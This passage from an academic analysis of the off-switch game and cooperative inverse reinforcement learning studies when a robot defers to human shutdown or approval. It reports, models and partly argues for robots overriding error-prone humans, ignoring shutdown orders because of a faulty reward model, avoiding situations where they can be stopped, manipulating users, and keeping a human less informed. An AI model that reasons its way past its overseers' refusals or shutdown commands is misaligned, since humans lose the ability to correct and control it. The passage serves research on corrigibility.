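This affects how a designer might build the switch. If Alice's refusal cuts Rob's power automatically, Rob has a reason to avoid asking her. If her refusal is only a message, Rob has no reason to avoid asking but may not obey her. Neth calls an incentive to listen without an incentive to obey "cold comfort".

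The distinction fits the individual reading well. On that reading, Alice's answer is useful to Rob as evidence, but he has no separate reason to let her decide. Letting her decide does no harm if he would have followed her answer anyway, but it never helps. Milli and colleagues' robot applies this reasoning fully, since it listens to every order but makes the choice itself.

On the team reading, Rob's part is to propose an action, wait, and let Alice decide. A robot that asks and then overrides her answer is therefore no longer carrying out the plan. But this doesn't show that the plan is still the best one, and a team that knows Alice makes mistakes might prefer another.

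### The same mistakes in a team

Suppose Alice answers wrongly 5% of the time. A simple team reasoner ranks the joint plans on the assumption that both players will do their parts. On that assumption, the best plan is still for Rob to wait and for Alice to approve only the rooms she wants, which would be worth 40.5, so Rob waits. But with Alice's actual error rate, waiting is worth only 38.45, 1.55 less than booking at once.

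Here the two readings lead to different actions, and the team reasoner chooses the worse one, because it follows the plan that would be best if no one on Rob's team made mistakes.

Bacharach's own theory avoids this. As in the phone example, his team reasoner allows for the probability that others won't do their parts before choosing the best plan for the group. Gold explains that Bacharach called this circumspect team reasoning.

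Bacharach was thinking of people who do not identify with the group, whereas Alice may identify with it completely and press the wrong button. Still, his method can be extended to her lapses. Let ω now be the probability that she answers correctly. If she does, the plan is worth 40.5 on average. If she lapses, she refuses every room she wants and approves every room she doesn't, which is worth −0.5. The plan in which Rob waits is then worth

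40.5ω − 0.5(1 − ω)

This is above 40 only if ω is above 98.8%, so Rob stops waiting when the error rate passes 1.2%. The individual reasoner has the same threshold because both now make the same calculation. In both cases, Rob has to take Alice's error rate as given.

It is unclear whether an Alice who means to do her part but fails 5% of the time gives Rob the assurance that Sugden's version requires. Without that assurance, Rob won't reason as a team member. Even with it, he and Alice still have to decide what would be best for a team in which one member sometimes slips. At a 5% error rate, it would be better for them both if Rob booked without asking.

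Because the threshold is the same, circumspect team reasoning could seem to be just individual reasoning. Gold and Sugden discuss a suspicion of this kind in *Theories of Team Agency* (2007). They respond by writing out the steps of team reasoning, so that its rules and premises can be compared with those of individual reasoning. As a team reasoner, Rob would start from a different question than as an individual reasoner. But both questions lead to the same action at every value of ε, so Alice's error rate gives no evidence about which one Rob started from.

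A team might also look for a better plan than the two considered so far. Suppose Rob asks again whenever Alice refuses and treats her second answer as final. If her mistakes are independent, this plan is worth 40.35 at a 5% error rate, more than booking without asking. It remains better until the error rate reaches 10%. An individual reasoner who thought of this plan would choose it too.

The second question helps if Rob misheard Alice or her finger slipped, but not if she is lying or deceiving herself, because she would probably give the same answer again. Letting Rob repeat the question is also dangerous. If mistakes are independent and happen 5% of the time, a third question would raise the expected payoff slightly further, so by his own calculation Rob should press her even after she has refused twice.

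### Whether Rob should override Alice

One answer is that a robot should override an error-prone human. The toddler is the clearest example. Milli and colleagues give a similar one, in which a self-driving car should let its owner take over if the car is going too fast in the snow, but should not let a child switch it to manual by accident. A robot that always obeys can never perform better than the person giving the orders.

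The hotel case also supports this answer, though less comfortably. Alice wants 900 out of 1,000 bookings. At a 5% error rate, she mistakenly refuses 45 of those and correctly refuses 95 of the other 100. If Rob books all 140 anyway, she gains 2,025 from the 45 rooms she wants and loses 475 on the 95 she doesn't, for a net gain of 1,550. But Rob has gone against her real wishes in about two thirds of the refusals.

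The payoffs count only what the rooms are worth to Alice. If she also minded Rob booking without permission, and each such booking were worth 1.55 less to her, Rob would no longer gain by overriding her. He would then have a reason to respect her refusals that did not depend on their accuracy. In the original game she has no such preference.

On the opposite view, Rob's override defeats the purpose of the off switch. Neth accepts that Rob is, in a clear sense, acting rationally, and that its reasoning looks acceptable if its prior is reasonable. But designers turned to the off-switch game because they could not write down what people want. Writing down the right prior would presumably be just as hard, and a robot with a strange prior could use the same reasoning to ignore a refusal it should have obeyed.

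Neth argues that even very rare failures of deference would matter, because a single one could be catastrophic if its effects were irreversible. In an example he takes from Russell, a robot has a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. The robot is confident that people would accept this and suspects that their answer might mislead it, so it goes ahead without asking. Neth also sees little reason to expect such failures to be extremely rare, since people often give misleading signals about what they want.

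High stakes alone would not make Rob override Alice. Suppose Rob believed that each room Alice doesn't want would leave her 300 worse off on average, instead of 5. At the same 5% error rate, asking would be worth about 37 and booking without asking only 10.5, so Rob would ask. Rob overrides her when it believes little can go wrong. People who call the override correct assume this belief is sound, while those who call it a failure ask what happens if it isn't.

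The team reading does not settle the matter either. In the best plan for the car and the toddler, the toddler has no veto, so the car does its part by driving on. A circumspect Rob could likewise conclude that the best plan gives Alice no veto once her error rate passes 1.2%. The objection that the decision was still Alice's requires treating Rob's part as a binding role that it does not reconsider each time its own calculation favours departing from it.

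Milli and colleagues take a position between the two answers. They want robots eventually to decide intelligently when to follow orders, but they think it is crucial for now that robots err on the side of obedience, because any model of human preferences and behaviour will almost certainly be wrong somewhere. In Neth's hotel case, with an error rate of 5% and an accurate prior, erring on the side of obedience would leave Alice 1.55 worse off per booking.

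## When the robot knows things the human does not

Human error gives R a reason to bypass H, but R can have one even if H never errs. In the original game, H knows U_a exactly, so nothing R has seen could improve her decision. A real assistant may have read code or sensor data that the human hasn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) extends the game to cases where each player sees only part of the situation.

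Their game goes as follows:

1. Chance draws a state S from a prior that both players know. The state includes everything that affects the payoff, including H's preferences.
2. H and R each receive a private observation that depends on S.
3. R and H choose among the same moves as in the original game.
4. Both players receive u_a(S) if the action goes ahead and u_o(S) if it does not. In the examples below, u_o is always 0.

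The other assumptions favour deference as much as before. H is rational, asking is free, and both players know the rules and share the payoff. Garber and colleagues then look for the best joint plan, which must now specify what each player does after each possible observation.

### The File Deletion Game

H wants to delete some files. Her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0 with equal probability, and only she knows which. R has code for the job that is equally likely to be legacy code, which works only on 1.0, or modern code, which works only on 2.0. Only R knows which kind it has. The payoffs from running the code are:

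| H's version | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

Modern code crashes version 1.0, while legacy code fails harmlessly on version 2.0. Working code is worth more on 2.0 because it runs faster there.

Suppose R always asks. H then learns nothing about the code from being asked, so she has to decide based on her version alone. If she has version 1.0, the code is worth −1 on average, so she refuses. If she has version 2.0, it is worth 2 on average, so she approves. The plan is worth (−1 + 5)/4 = 1 on average.

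Now suppose R runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. H answers as before, refusing on 1.0 and approving on 2.0. Legacy code then runs on both versions, for payoffs of 3 and −1, and modern code runs only on 2.0, for a payoff of 5. This plan is worth (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4.

Garber and colleagues show that no other plan does as well. A perfect plan would be worth (3 + 5)/4 = 2, but the players can't achieve it. Each kind of code is good on one version and bad on the other, so R would have to ask about both kinds. On version 1.0, H would then have to approve legacy code and refuse modern code without knowing which one R had.

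H's answers are right for modern code. But if R asked about legacy code too, she would refuse it on version 1.0, where it works, and approve it on version 2.0, where it doesn't. Given her answers, R expects 1 from running legacy code without asking, 0 from switching itself off, and −1/2 from asking. Running it without asking is therefore R's best response to H, and it is also R's part in the best joint plan.

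### What a question means

If H knows the plan, she learns from R's question that the code is modern. Garber and colleagues describe waiting as implicit communication, since it can carry one bit of information about what R has seen.

The same bit could have the opposite meaning. Suppose R asks only about legacy code and switches itself off if the code is modern. H then approves on 1.0 and refuses on 2.0, and the plan is worth 3/4. Neither player can improve on this by changing strategy alone, so this is a second equilibrium. The paper does not discuss it, but it follows from the payoffs. The table shows the results when the players follow the same convention and when they follow different ones.

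| | H takes a question to mean modern code | H takes a question to mean legacy code |
|---|---|---|
| R asks about modern code, runs legacy code | 7/4 | −3/4 |
| R asks about legacy code, switches off with modern code | −1/4 | 3/4 |

This has the structure of Hi-Lo, so a team reasoner picks the better convention. Unlike in the hotel game, R can't rule out the worse equilibrium by working backwards from H's decision, because H does receive questions in that equilibrium and answers them sensibly given what they mean.

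An individual reasoner can still arrive at the plan worth 7/4 by assuming that H attaches no meaning to the question. H would then go by her version alone, refusing on 1.0 and approving on 2.0, and R's best reply would be to play its part in that plan. The individual reading fails only if R has come to expect the other convention.

### Telling the human more, or the robot less

In two extreme cases, one player can make the whole decision. If R's observation adds nothing to what H's observation reveals about the state, as in the original off-switch game, there is a best plan in which R always waits. If H's observation adds nothing to R's, there is a best plan in which R never waits. Both results hold even if neither player knows the full state.

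R does not always wait more often when H knows more or when R knows less, though a designer might expect it to. Garber and colleagues give a counterexample for each case.

In the first, H's system is version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, and R has code of type A or type B. All six combinations are equally likely.

| H's version | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

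If H can see only the first digit of her version number, the best plan is for R to always ask. She approves if the version is 2.0 and refuses otherwise, and the plan is worth 1.

If she can see the full number, she can refuse on 1.0 and approve on 1.1 and 2.0. For code B, this blocks the loss of 5 and keeps both gains of 3. For code A, it blocks a gain of 1 and allows a loss of 2. R therefore does better to ask only about code B and run code A without asking, which is worth 4/3. Always asking would now be worth 7/6, so her extra knowledge would help under that rule too, but not as much.

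In the second counterexample, R is a bug-fixing assistant that might introduce new bugs. H is equally likely to be a novice or an expert programmer, and her code is equally likely to have few, some or many bugs.

| | Few bugs | Some bugs | Many bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Expert | −4 | −1 | 2 |

If R can tell all three levels apart, it asks when there are few or some bugs, and H approves only if she is a novice. With many bugs, R's help is worth having whether or not H is a novice, so it goes ahead. This plan achieves every gain and avoids every loss, for a value of 11/6.

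Now suppose R cannot tell "some" from "many". It goes ahead in both cases, because the gain of 2 for an expert with many bugs outweighs the loss of 1 for an expert with some. R asks only when there are few bugs, and the plan is worth 5/3. With less information, R asks in one third of cases instead of two thirds.

Better information for either player never lowers the value of the best plan. It lets the players act in combinations of states that they could not pick out before, and the best plan uses the most valuable combination. This may require R to wait more often or less often.

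### Letting them talk

Garber and colleagues also let each player send one free message before R moves. If R can report everything it has observed, there is a best plan in which it always waits. If H can report everything, there is a best plan in which R never waits. Allowing more possible messages never makes the best plan worse.

Between these extremes, the effects on deference are again hard to predict. Giving R one more possible message can change it from always waiting to almost never waiting. (In the paper's example, a plan in which R always waits is still tied for best, but a small increase in one payoff breaks the tie, so the result stands.) Restricting H's messages can also make R wait less. In another example, R waits in 40% of cases if H can send one bit but in only 20% if she can send nothing, and the best plan's value falls from 1.3 to 1.

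These effects do not depend on H inferring anything from R's decision to ask. Garber and colleagues also consider a human who ignores that decision and relies only on her own observation. She gives the same answers in the operating-system and bug-fixing examples, so both counterexamples still hold.

With this human, better information can even lower the payoff. In one example, there are three possible situations, and the action is always harmful in the third. If she can tell only whether she is in the third, she approves in the first two, and R switches itself off whenever it knows that her approval would do more harm than good. The payoff is 1/2. If she can also tell the first two apart, she refuses in the second because the action is bad there on average. R can then no longer act on what it knows about the good cases without also bypassing her in the bad ones. The payoff falls to 1/3, which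 would give a robot that could choose what she sees a reason to keep her less informed.

### Doing one's part without deferring

In the File Deletion Game, the best joint plan is for R to wait when the code is modern and bypass H when it is legacy. On the team reading, doing its part therefore sometimes requires R not to defer, so a designer can't ensure deference just by building a team reasoner. The individual reading has the same problem, because a best replier bypasses H in the same cases.

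Finding R's part can also be difficult. Garber and colleagues prove that deciding whether any joint plan is worth at least a given amount is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case quickly. If H ignores the meaning of R's questions, her answers are fixed, and R can work out its best reply quickly.

Someone who wants R to defer could reply that H would not endorse a plan if she cannot check that R is following it. In the plan worth 7/4, R sometimes runs code without permission, and H has to trust that it does so only with legacy code. She might prefer a rule that R never runs anything without permission. The best plan under that rule is worth 5/4, and it has R ask about modern code and switch itself off with legacy code. H could catch a violation without seeing any code, since any code that ran without her approval would break the rule.

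Whether she should prefer this rule depends on how far she trusts R. Suppose that under the more permissive plan there is a probability q that R runs whatever code it has without asking. That behaviour is worth 1/2, so the permissive plan is worth

7/4 · (1 − q) + 1/2 · q

This falls below 5/4 only if q is above 40%. But if a crash were worth −50 instead of −5, H should choose the stricter rule as soon as q passed 4%. (These calculations extend the paper's example, in which H knows R's policy and has no such doubt.)

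She might be able to check afterwards, since each combination of code and version has a different result. But she might learn of a violation only from a crash. Tong's warehouse operator is in a similar position. If the robot pulls an item from a faulty shelf, it has a 90% chance of dropping the item or toppling the stack, which never happens with a sound shelf. After one accident, she would know that the shelf was faulty, as the robot already did.

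The reply also raises the question of whether the payoffs include everything H cares about. If they do, she has no reason to reject the best plan when she is sure that R will follow it. Garber and colleagues warn that a payoff function may not capture her full preferences, so a plan that maximizes it is not always desirable. If H disliked each unapproved run by more than 1 unit of payoff, as Alice might dislike an unapproved booking, the rule requiring permission would be better for H even with a perfectly reliable robot.

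### When a CIRL agent shuts down as it should

In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) use a more general model to ask when a robot can be relied on to shut down. The robot first acts in ways that may influence H, then H may request shutdown, and then the robot decides whether to shut down. They call the robot "shutdown aligned" if it is certain to shut down whenever continuing would be worse in expectation, given what H has observed. A shutdown-aligned robot may also shut down when it doesn't need to.

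They prove that a robot that maximizes H's utility, as in CIRL, is shutdown aligned under four conditions:

1. **R knows H's values.** By the time it decides whether to shut down, its observations have settled what she wants.
2. **R controls shutdown.** If it decides to stop, it really does stop, along with any other agents it has created.
3. **H never requests shutdown when carrying on would be better.** Her requests are therefore reliable evidence that R should stop.
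4. **R knows everything H has observed.** It has no gap in its knowledge of the facts on which she would base a request.

The first and fourth conditions let R work out when an attentive H would request shutdown. The third condition guarantees that shutdown is better in those cases, so R chooses it, and the second guarantees that R's choice takes effect.

The fourth condition matters because R has to stop in the right cases even if H fails to ask, and R can't work out which cases those are from her values alone. The File Deletion Game illustrates the problem, though it doesn't fit this model exactly, since H has no chance to make a request if R runs the code at once. R knows what every outcome is worth to H and controls whether the code runs. But it doesn't know which version she has, so it runs legacy code on 2.0 when it should stop. If R could see her version, it would run only code that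 worked, and the payoff would rise from 7/4 to 2.

But the conditions that make R's shutdown reliable would also remove its need to ask H anything. A robot that knows H's values and everything she has observed is in the second extreme case that Garber and colleagues describe, where there is a best plan in which the robot never waits.

Carey and Everitt illustrate the difference with a chatbot that manipulates its user and then does the opposite of what she requests. It can still be shutdown aligned if it works out what she really wants and stops when it should. But if she came to care only about being obeyed, the chatbot would leave her worse off than if it had shut down.

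They therefore define a stricter property, "shutdown instructability", with three parts. The robot shuts down whenever H requests it. It ensures that she is vigilant, meaning that she requests shutdown whenever she expects letting it continue to be worse than shutting it down. It is also cautious, meaning that shutting it down is not expected to do harm. This last requirement stops the robot from making itself indispensable.

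Vigilance is one answer to the worry about plans that H cannot check. She can be vigilant while knowing very little if she requests shutdown often enough. Knowing more about what R will do lets her avoid unnecessary requests. Carey and Everitt prove that obedience and vigilance together are equivalent to a guarantee that R leaves H at least as well off in expectation as shutdown would, even if her values or behaviour change, as long as the change does not make her less vigilant.

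Another of their theorems shows when a shutdown-aligned robot must rely on H. Suppose R is cautious, controls shutdown, and does not always shut down. Suppose also that whenever H might request shutdown or fail to be vigilant, R cannot rule out that stopping is right. Then R can be shutdown aligned only by keeping H vigilant and following the requests she actually makes.

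## When the robot's prior or reward model is wrong

We have so far assumed that R's beliefs about H's preferences are accurate, even when H makes mistakes. In the off-switch game, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume "for now" that R's initial beliefs match the distribution that produces U_a. They warn that an overconfident robot will be hard to correct, but leave the effects of a wrong model to future work.

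A model is misspecified if it is wrong in a way that R cannot correct by learning. The error might be in R's prior, its reward function, or its assumptions about how H behaves. A badly wrong prior is harmless if R is sure that H never makes a mistake, because R then loses nothing by deferring to her. R no longer defers when it thinks H might make rare mistakes and its model also includes no good reason for her to stop it.

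### A robot with a sign error

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, constructs a robot of this kind. It chooses between a risky path, worth 2 − 52θ to H, and a safe path, worth 1. The parameter θ describes H's preferences and is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and only H knows its value. She tells R which path to take, but R makes the decision.

With probability 0.9, R has the right reward function. With probability 0.1, its code contains a sign error, and R believes that the risky path is worth 2 + 52θ. R does not know that such an error is possible.

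| | θ = 0 | θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Risky path, true value | 2 | −50 |
| Risky path, as the faulty robot values it | 2 | 54 |
| Safe path | 1 | 1 |

A robot with the right function follows H's orders. It concludes that θ is almost certainly 0 if she orders the risky path and almost certainly 1 if she orders the safe path.

The faulty robot takes the risky path whatever H orders, because 2 and 54 are both more than 1. It is still uncertain about θ, but θ only affects how much better the risky path is. Carey's robot assumes that H chooses at random less than 1% of the time and otherwise gives the best order. Under the faulty robot's reward function, the safe path is never best, so an order to take it can only be a random choice. Such an order is equally likely whether θ is 0 or 1, so the robot learns nothing about θ from it and still expects the risky path to be worth 28 on average.

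In the terms of the off-switch game, U_a is the risky path's advantage over the safe one. Its true value is 1 or −51, but the faulty robot thinks it is 1 or 53. By Theorem 1, R has a positive incentive to defer only if it thinks the action might be harmful. This robot thinks the risky path is better in both cases, so it has no such incentive.

The sign error coincides with θ = 1 in 0.1 × 0.5 = 5% of games. Each of these games is worth −50, so they contribute −2.5 to the expected value. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the other 95% can contribute at most 1.9, and the expected value is negative whatever H does. With the best possible orders, it is −1.05.

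### A shutdown order that the robot can ignore

Carey then adds a shutdown option. Once R is on the risky path, H can order it to shut down, which is worth 0. This does not help, because the faulty robot uses the same faulty reward function to decide whether to obey. It expects at least 2 from carrying on and 0 from stopping, so it carries on, and the 5% of cases still contribute −2.5.

The result changes if the programmers hard-code compliance, so that R always shuts down on command but otherwise acts on its own calculations. H can now order the safe path and then, if R takes the risky one, order it to shut down. A working robot takes the safe path, for a payoff of 1, while a faulty one takes the risky path and then shuts down on command, for a payoff of 0. The expected value is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9.

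H can do even better by using what she knows about θ. If θ is 0, the risky path is worth 2 and even the faulty robot is right to take it, so she can let it continue. If she orders the safe path and shutdown only when θ is 1, the game is worth 1.45, compared with 1.5 for a robot without the fault. These two figures follow from Carey's payoffs but are not in the paper. Hard-coded compliance therefore recovers almost the entire loss, even though the reward function is still wrong.

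But compliance is not enough if R can avoid situations in which H can tell it to stop. A faulty robot that expects to lose by shutting down has a reason to avoid them, and if it does, the loss of 50 returns. Carey finds that rewarding R for shutting down does not reliably fix this. If the reward is large, a working robot shuts down too, and H gets nothing from it. If the reward equals what R expected to gain by carrying on, a slight advantage either way decides whether R stays within reach of the off switch or avoids it.

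Carey's faulty robot does exactly what H rejected, which is a worse kind of failure than some others in the literature. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, examines robots whose model of the game is correct, but relaxes the assumptions that the game has one round, that H is rational, and that her feedback is free. In a game with 100 rounds, for example, a robot that H tells to shut off may do nothing for the rest of that round and propose a different action in the next. It has disobeyed her without doing what she rejected. The post finds that this is typical of its examples and suggests that corrigibility may "fail gracefully".

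### Missing and extra features

A programmer might catch a sign error. Milli and colleagues study a mistake that would be harder to notice, in which R's list of the things H cares about is too short or too long. They use the same simulation as before but change the number of features in R's model from the correct ten.

If R's model was missing features, R disobeyed too often, and its autonomy advantage could become negative, meaning H would have been better off with a robot that always obeyed. If the model had extra, irrelevant features, R obeyed more often than it would have with the right model. It still did better than a robot that always obeyed, and it eventually gained the largest possible advantage because it could learn to give the irrelevant features no weight.

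The hotel case suggests why omissions are so damaging. Suppose Rob rates hotels only on location and room size, while Alice also cares about noise. Of the three hotels she can choose from, one is poor on both of Rob's measures, one is average on both, and one is good on both. Alice orders the average one because it is quiet. Rob cannot explain this by any weighting of location and size, because she should want the good hotel if she prefers higher scores and the poor one if she prefers lower scores. Rob therefore won't book the hotel she ordered.

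Milli and colleagues use three actions arranged this way to prove that a robot acting on an estimate of H's preferences never follows an order that its model cannot explain. Extra features probably make the robot more likely to follow orders, because they give it more possible explanations for each one. The paper concludes that designers should err toward including too many features.

This advice protects against omissions, but not against every error. Carey's robot has the right parameter, θ, and the right prior over it, but it converts θ into a reward incorrectly. A longer list of features would not correct that.

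### Testing the model during a trial period

A robot might also be able to detect that its model is wrong. Milli and colleagues propose a test based on the maximum-likelihood robot. If its model is right, this robot should agree with almost any order when that order is its only evidence, because some set of preferences will usually explain a single order. Frequent disagreement suggests that the model is missing something.

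The test has three steps:

1. For a fixed number of rounds, called the burn-in period, R obeys every order.
2. For each of these orders, R also works out whether it would have chosen the same action if it had estimated H's preferences from that order alone.
3. If it would have agreed almost every time, R starts acting on its own estimates. If not, it continues to obey every order.

In the simulation, the burn-in period lasted ten orders. The robot that used the test did better than one that didn't when features were missing, and just as well when none were. The test might not work for the best possible robot, because that robot may reject a first order even if its model is right.

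Carey constructs a case in which R's model passes the test but R still acts badly. In every round, H chooses a better action, a⁺, over a worse one, a⁻. R's model represents both as a single action, a, and whenever R decides to do a, it does a⁻. During the burn-in period, R sees H choose a every time, as it predicted. It concludes that its model is accurate and then does a⁻ in every later round, so the losses can grow without limit. If a⁺ were shutting down, R could ignore shutdown orders forever.

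The test fails here because R checks its predictions using the same categories that contain the mistake. Always obeying might not help either, because R would still do the wrong thing if it used the same faulty code to carry out an order. Milli and colleagues designed their test to detect missing features, and it may still do that, but the counterexample shows that passing it is not good evidence that the rest of the model is sound.

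### A small shutdown module

The theorems about deference remain valid, but Carey's examples violate their assumptions. For instance, Milli and colleagues prove that the best possible robot never does worse than an obedient one, but their proof requires R to have correct beliefs about θ given the evidence. Carey adds that a wrong prior would cause the same trouble as the sign error, and that a badly chosen discount rate, which sets how much R values later rewards, could cause related problems.

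On this view, R's uncertainty alone would guarantee that it shuts down only if R were uncertain about everything that could matter. Exact Bayesian reasoning about every possible world and set of values is intractable, so programmers would have to use approximations. These would need to be free of bugs and let R learn whatever later turned out to be important.

A shutdown button is meant for emergencies in which the other safeguards have failed, so Carey argues that it shouldn't depend on all of them working. The alternative is a module that watches for shutdown commands and is small and simple enough for programmers to verify rigorously. It would have to meet three conditions, even if the reward function, the prior or the set of available actions were wrong:

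- The module can override R's actions.
- R has no incentive to remove, damage or ignore the module.
- R has some small incentive to keep it.

Carey thinks it is quite feasible to describe such a system within the CIRL framework, but does not describe one. Overriding R's actions looks like an engineering problem. The other two conditions concern R's incentives, which depend on the calculations that may be wrong. The failed attempts to reward shutdown show that those incentives are hard to get right when the reward function is wrong.

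*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) also tries to make deference depend less on what R believes about H's preferences. It uses a small set of separate utilities to guarantee corrigibility in an adapted version of the partially observable off-switch game. It defines the off switch as working if waiting and then receiving an "off" command leads to a state in which the agent is off. This definition does not involve H's preferences, so a sign error in R's estimate of them would not affect it. R would still need an accurate model of what its actions lead to, which a robot that confused two actions might not have.

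A co-author of *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* replies to Carey that any method can fail if programmers implement it wrongly, although some methods are more fragile than others. As far as the co-author knows, the inventors of CIRL never claimed that it would make a robot corrigible under the conditions Carey introduced. This is a fair defence of the inventors, but a designer still has to compare how much must go right for each method to work. Hard-coded compliance worked in Carey's example even though the reward function was wrong. A robot that defers only because it is uncertain needs its uncertainty to include the mistake its programmers actually made.

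### Whether a prior is easier to write than a reward function

When H's answers can mislead R, whether R defers depends on its prior. As Neth argues, a good prior is presumably as hard to specify as a good reward function.

Suppose Alice gives the wrong answer 5% of the time, and the hotels Rob finds are really worth between −40 and 60 to her. Rob's prior runs from −10 to 90, so Rob books without asking, as before. Booking is worth only 10 on average, while asking would have been worth 16.7. Rob's wrong prior therefore lowers Alice's payoff by 6.7 per booking, even though Rob calculates correctly.

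In a case this simple, specifying a good enough prior may not be as hard as specifying a reward function, because the prior only has to leave Rob doubtful enough to ask, while a reward function has to rank the outcomes correctly. If Alice's error rate is 5% and Rob's prior is uniform with a width of 100, Rob asks as long as it puts the chance that she wants the room between 19% and 81%. The correct prior is centred on 10, but Rob would ask with any centre between about −31 and 31.

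However, this margin exists because the designer knows roughly what shape the prior should have and is unsure only about where to centre it. Designers are unlikely to know that much about people's preferences over everything a capable assistant might do. Carey's example also shows that even an exactly correct prior over θ doesn't help if R misinterprets θ.

A wrong model of H's behaviour can make a wrong prior harder to correct. A comment published with *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* describes an AI convinced that someone loves vanilla ice cream. If she asks for chocolate, the AI may decide that she has a bias against admitting her plain tastes. If the AI had been less certain, her request would have changed its mind.

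A designer could try to prevent this by making R believe that H never errs. According to the post, R would then keep deferring, but it would also draw false conclusions from her mistakes. If she approved a plan without noticing a subtle harm in it, R would conclude that the plan was good for her and rely on that conclusion in later decisions.

### One payoff and two priors

The team reading does not by itself solve the problem of a mistaken prior. Rob looks for the plan with the highest expected value for Alice and itself together, and it needs a prior to work that out. If it uses its own mistaken prior, the plan it finds is best for the team only according to that prior.

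Carey's faulty robot would make the same mistake if it reasoned as part of a team. The best joint plan under its reward function is for H to order the risky path and the robot to take it. If she ordered the safe path, the robot would conclude that she had made a mistake in her part of the plan and take the risky path anyway.

Assistance games avoid this problem by assuming a common prior. In the original definition of CIRL, θ is drawn from a distribution that both players know, so they have the same prior and it is correct.

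These games depend heavily on this assumption. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* explains that H can work out what R will believe after each of her actions because she knows R's prior. Her best policy can therefore depend on R's beliefs. If she didn't know R's prior, she couldn't be sure that R would understand a demonstration. The imaginary coordinator in the CIRL paper also needs a single prior to compare pairs of policies.

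If Rob and Alice have different priors, they can receive the same payoff from every outcome and still disagree about which plan is best. Suppose Alice has the correct prior, from −40 to 60, before she learns which hotel Rob has found. Her error rate is still 5%.

| Joint plan | Value by Rob's prior | Value by Alice's prior |
|---|---|---|
| Rob asks, and Alice decides | 38.45 | 16.7 |
| Rob books at once | 40 | 10 |
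| Rob does nothing | 0 | 0 |

Engineers have studied a similar problem in communication systems, where an encoder sends a signal and a decoder interprets it. According to *Quadratic Signaling with Prior Mismatch at an Encoder and Decoder* (2021), team theory requires every decision maker to use the same probabilistic model, though their information may differ. If their beliefs differ, the same cost function gives them different expected costs, and the team problem becomes a game between them.

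Communication can then fail completely. *Hypothesis Testing under Subjective Priors and Costs as a Signaling Game* (2019) considers a transmitter that signals which of two hypotheses is true. If the transmitter and receiver have the same priors and costs, an equilibrium usually exists and is always informative. If their priors or costs differ, the signal may convey nothing in some equilibria. Carey's faulty robot also learns nothing from an order to take the safe path, but the cause there is R's reward function.

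The disagreement also undermines the argument for team reasoning. Gold and Sugden's version requires common knowledge that one joint plan is better than all the others. Rob and Alice have no such plan, since Rob ranks booking first and Alice ranks asking first. The argument therefore assigns Rob no part, but Rob would realize this only if it knew that Alice's prior differed from its own.

Averaging their beliefs, as the two advertising robots could do, does not reliably solve the problem. It works in the hotel case, where asking would be worth about 27.6 and booking 25. But in Carey's example, the average of 2 − 52θ and 2 + 52θ is 2 whatever θ is, so a robot that used this average would still take the risky path every time.

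### Judging the plan by the human's beliefs

Rob could fix this by ranking the joint plans by Alice's prior. He would then use the last column of the table and ask. Carey's faulty robot would likewise value the risky path at 2 − 52θ and follow H's orders.

Rob has to use Alice's beliefs from before she learns which hotel Rob has found. Once she knows she wants the room, she would prefer Rob to book it at once, since asking creates a 5% chance that she will refuse by mistake. But Rob doesn't know what she knows, so its part in the plan cannot depend on her knowledge.

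Rob also has to find out what Alice believes. If it infers this from her behaviour, it relies on the same model that may be wrong. Carey's robot does not allow for an error in its reward function, so it would expect H to value the risky path at 2 + 52θ as well. H could tell it otherwise, but the faulty robot already treats what she tells it as a mistake.

Even if Rob knew exactly what Alice believed, her beliefs might not be the best ones for judging a plan. The toddler in the self-driving car may be quite sure she is a good judge of driving, and by her beliefs, the best plan would give her the off switch. If Tong's warehouse robot judged the plan by the operator's beliefs alone, it would ignore what its sensors had detected about the faulty shelf.

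A more careful version of this repair would use H's beliefs about what she wants and R's beliefs about the facts. This would work for the shelf, but many priors combine the two kinds of belief. Rob's prior about a hotel depends both on what Alice likes and on what the city's hotels are like, and Rob would have to separate these to know which of its beliefs to replace.

### Letting the human assign the parts

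The other repair is for Alice to choose the plan and tell Rob its part, such as asking before every booking. Rob doesn't need to know her prior or agree with it, because Rob no longer decides which plan is best.

Carey's hard-coded robot is a limited example of this. The programmers give it one fixed part, shutting down on command, and leave everything else to its calculations. The robot never discovers its sign error, but H can still prevent the loss.

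To benefit from this repair, Alice has to decide what Rob does, because announcing her plan first is not enough. The 2021 signalling paper treats cooperation between parties with different beliefs as a leader-follower game, in which the encoder accounts for the decoder's inaccurate model. But the follower still chooses its own best reply. If Alice announces that she will answer every question carefully, and Rob knows her error rate is 5%, Rob will still book without asking because booking looks better under its own prior. The 2019 paper also finds that the leader-follower solution is not robust to small differences in priors and costs.

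How Rob's part is defined also matters. If Alice's instruction were "Ask if you are unsure whether I want the room", the decision would depend on Rob's mistaken prior, which makes Rob 90% sure that she does. With "Ask before every booking", Rob only has to recognize a booking, which Alice can recognize too. This rule can still fail if Rob misidentifies the event, as Carey's robot does when it treats two actions as one.

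A fixed rule also prevents Rob from using its prior when the prior is right. If the hotels are actually worth between −10 and 90, asking every time lowers the expected payoff by 1.55. If they are worth between −40 and 60, asking every time raises it by 6.7. Alice should therefore impose the rule if she thinks there is more than about a 19% chance that Rob has the wrong prior. In Carey's example, hard-coded compliance has no such disadvantage because H does not give mistaken shutdown orders, so it is worth having however unlikely the sign error is.

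On the individual reading, the only remedy for a wrong prior is to correct it, so neither repair fits. A designer could still force Rob to ask Alice, but Rob's calculation would no longer explain why it asked. The team reading at least gives Alice's judgment a role, since the plan belongs to both of them. But team reasoning assumes that they agree on which plan is best, so it cannot settle whose beliefs should decide when they disagree.

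Rob's prior also stays the same after Alice assigns the parts. Rob calculates that each question it asks her lowers the expected payoff by 1.55, so her rule protects her only if Rob follows it despite that calculation.

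## Whether a role can bind a robot that calculates it should not defer

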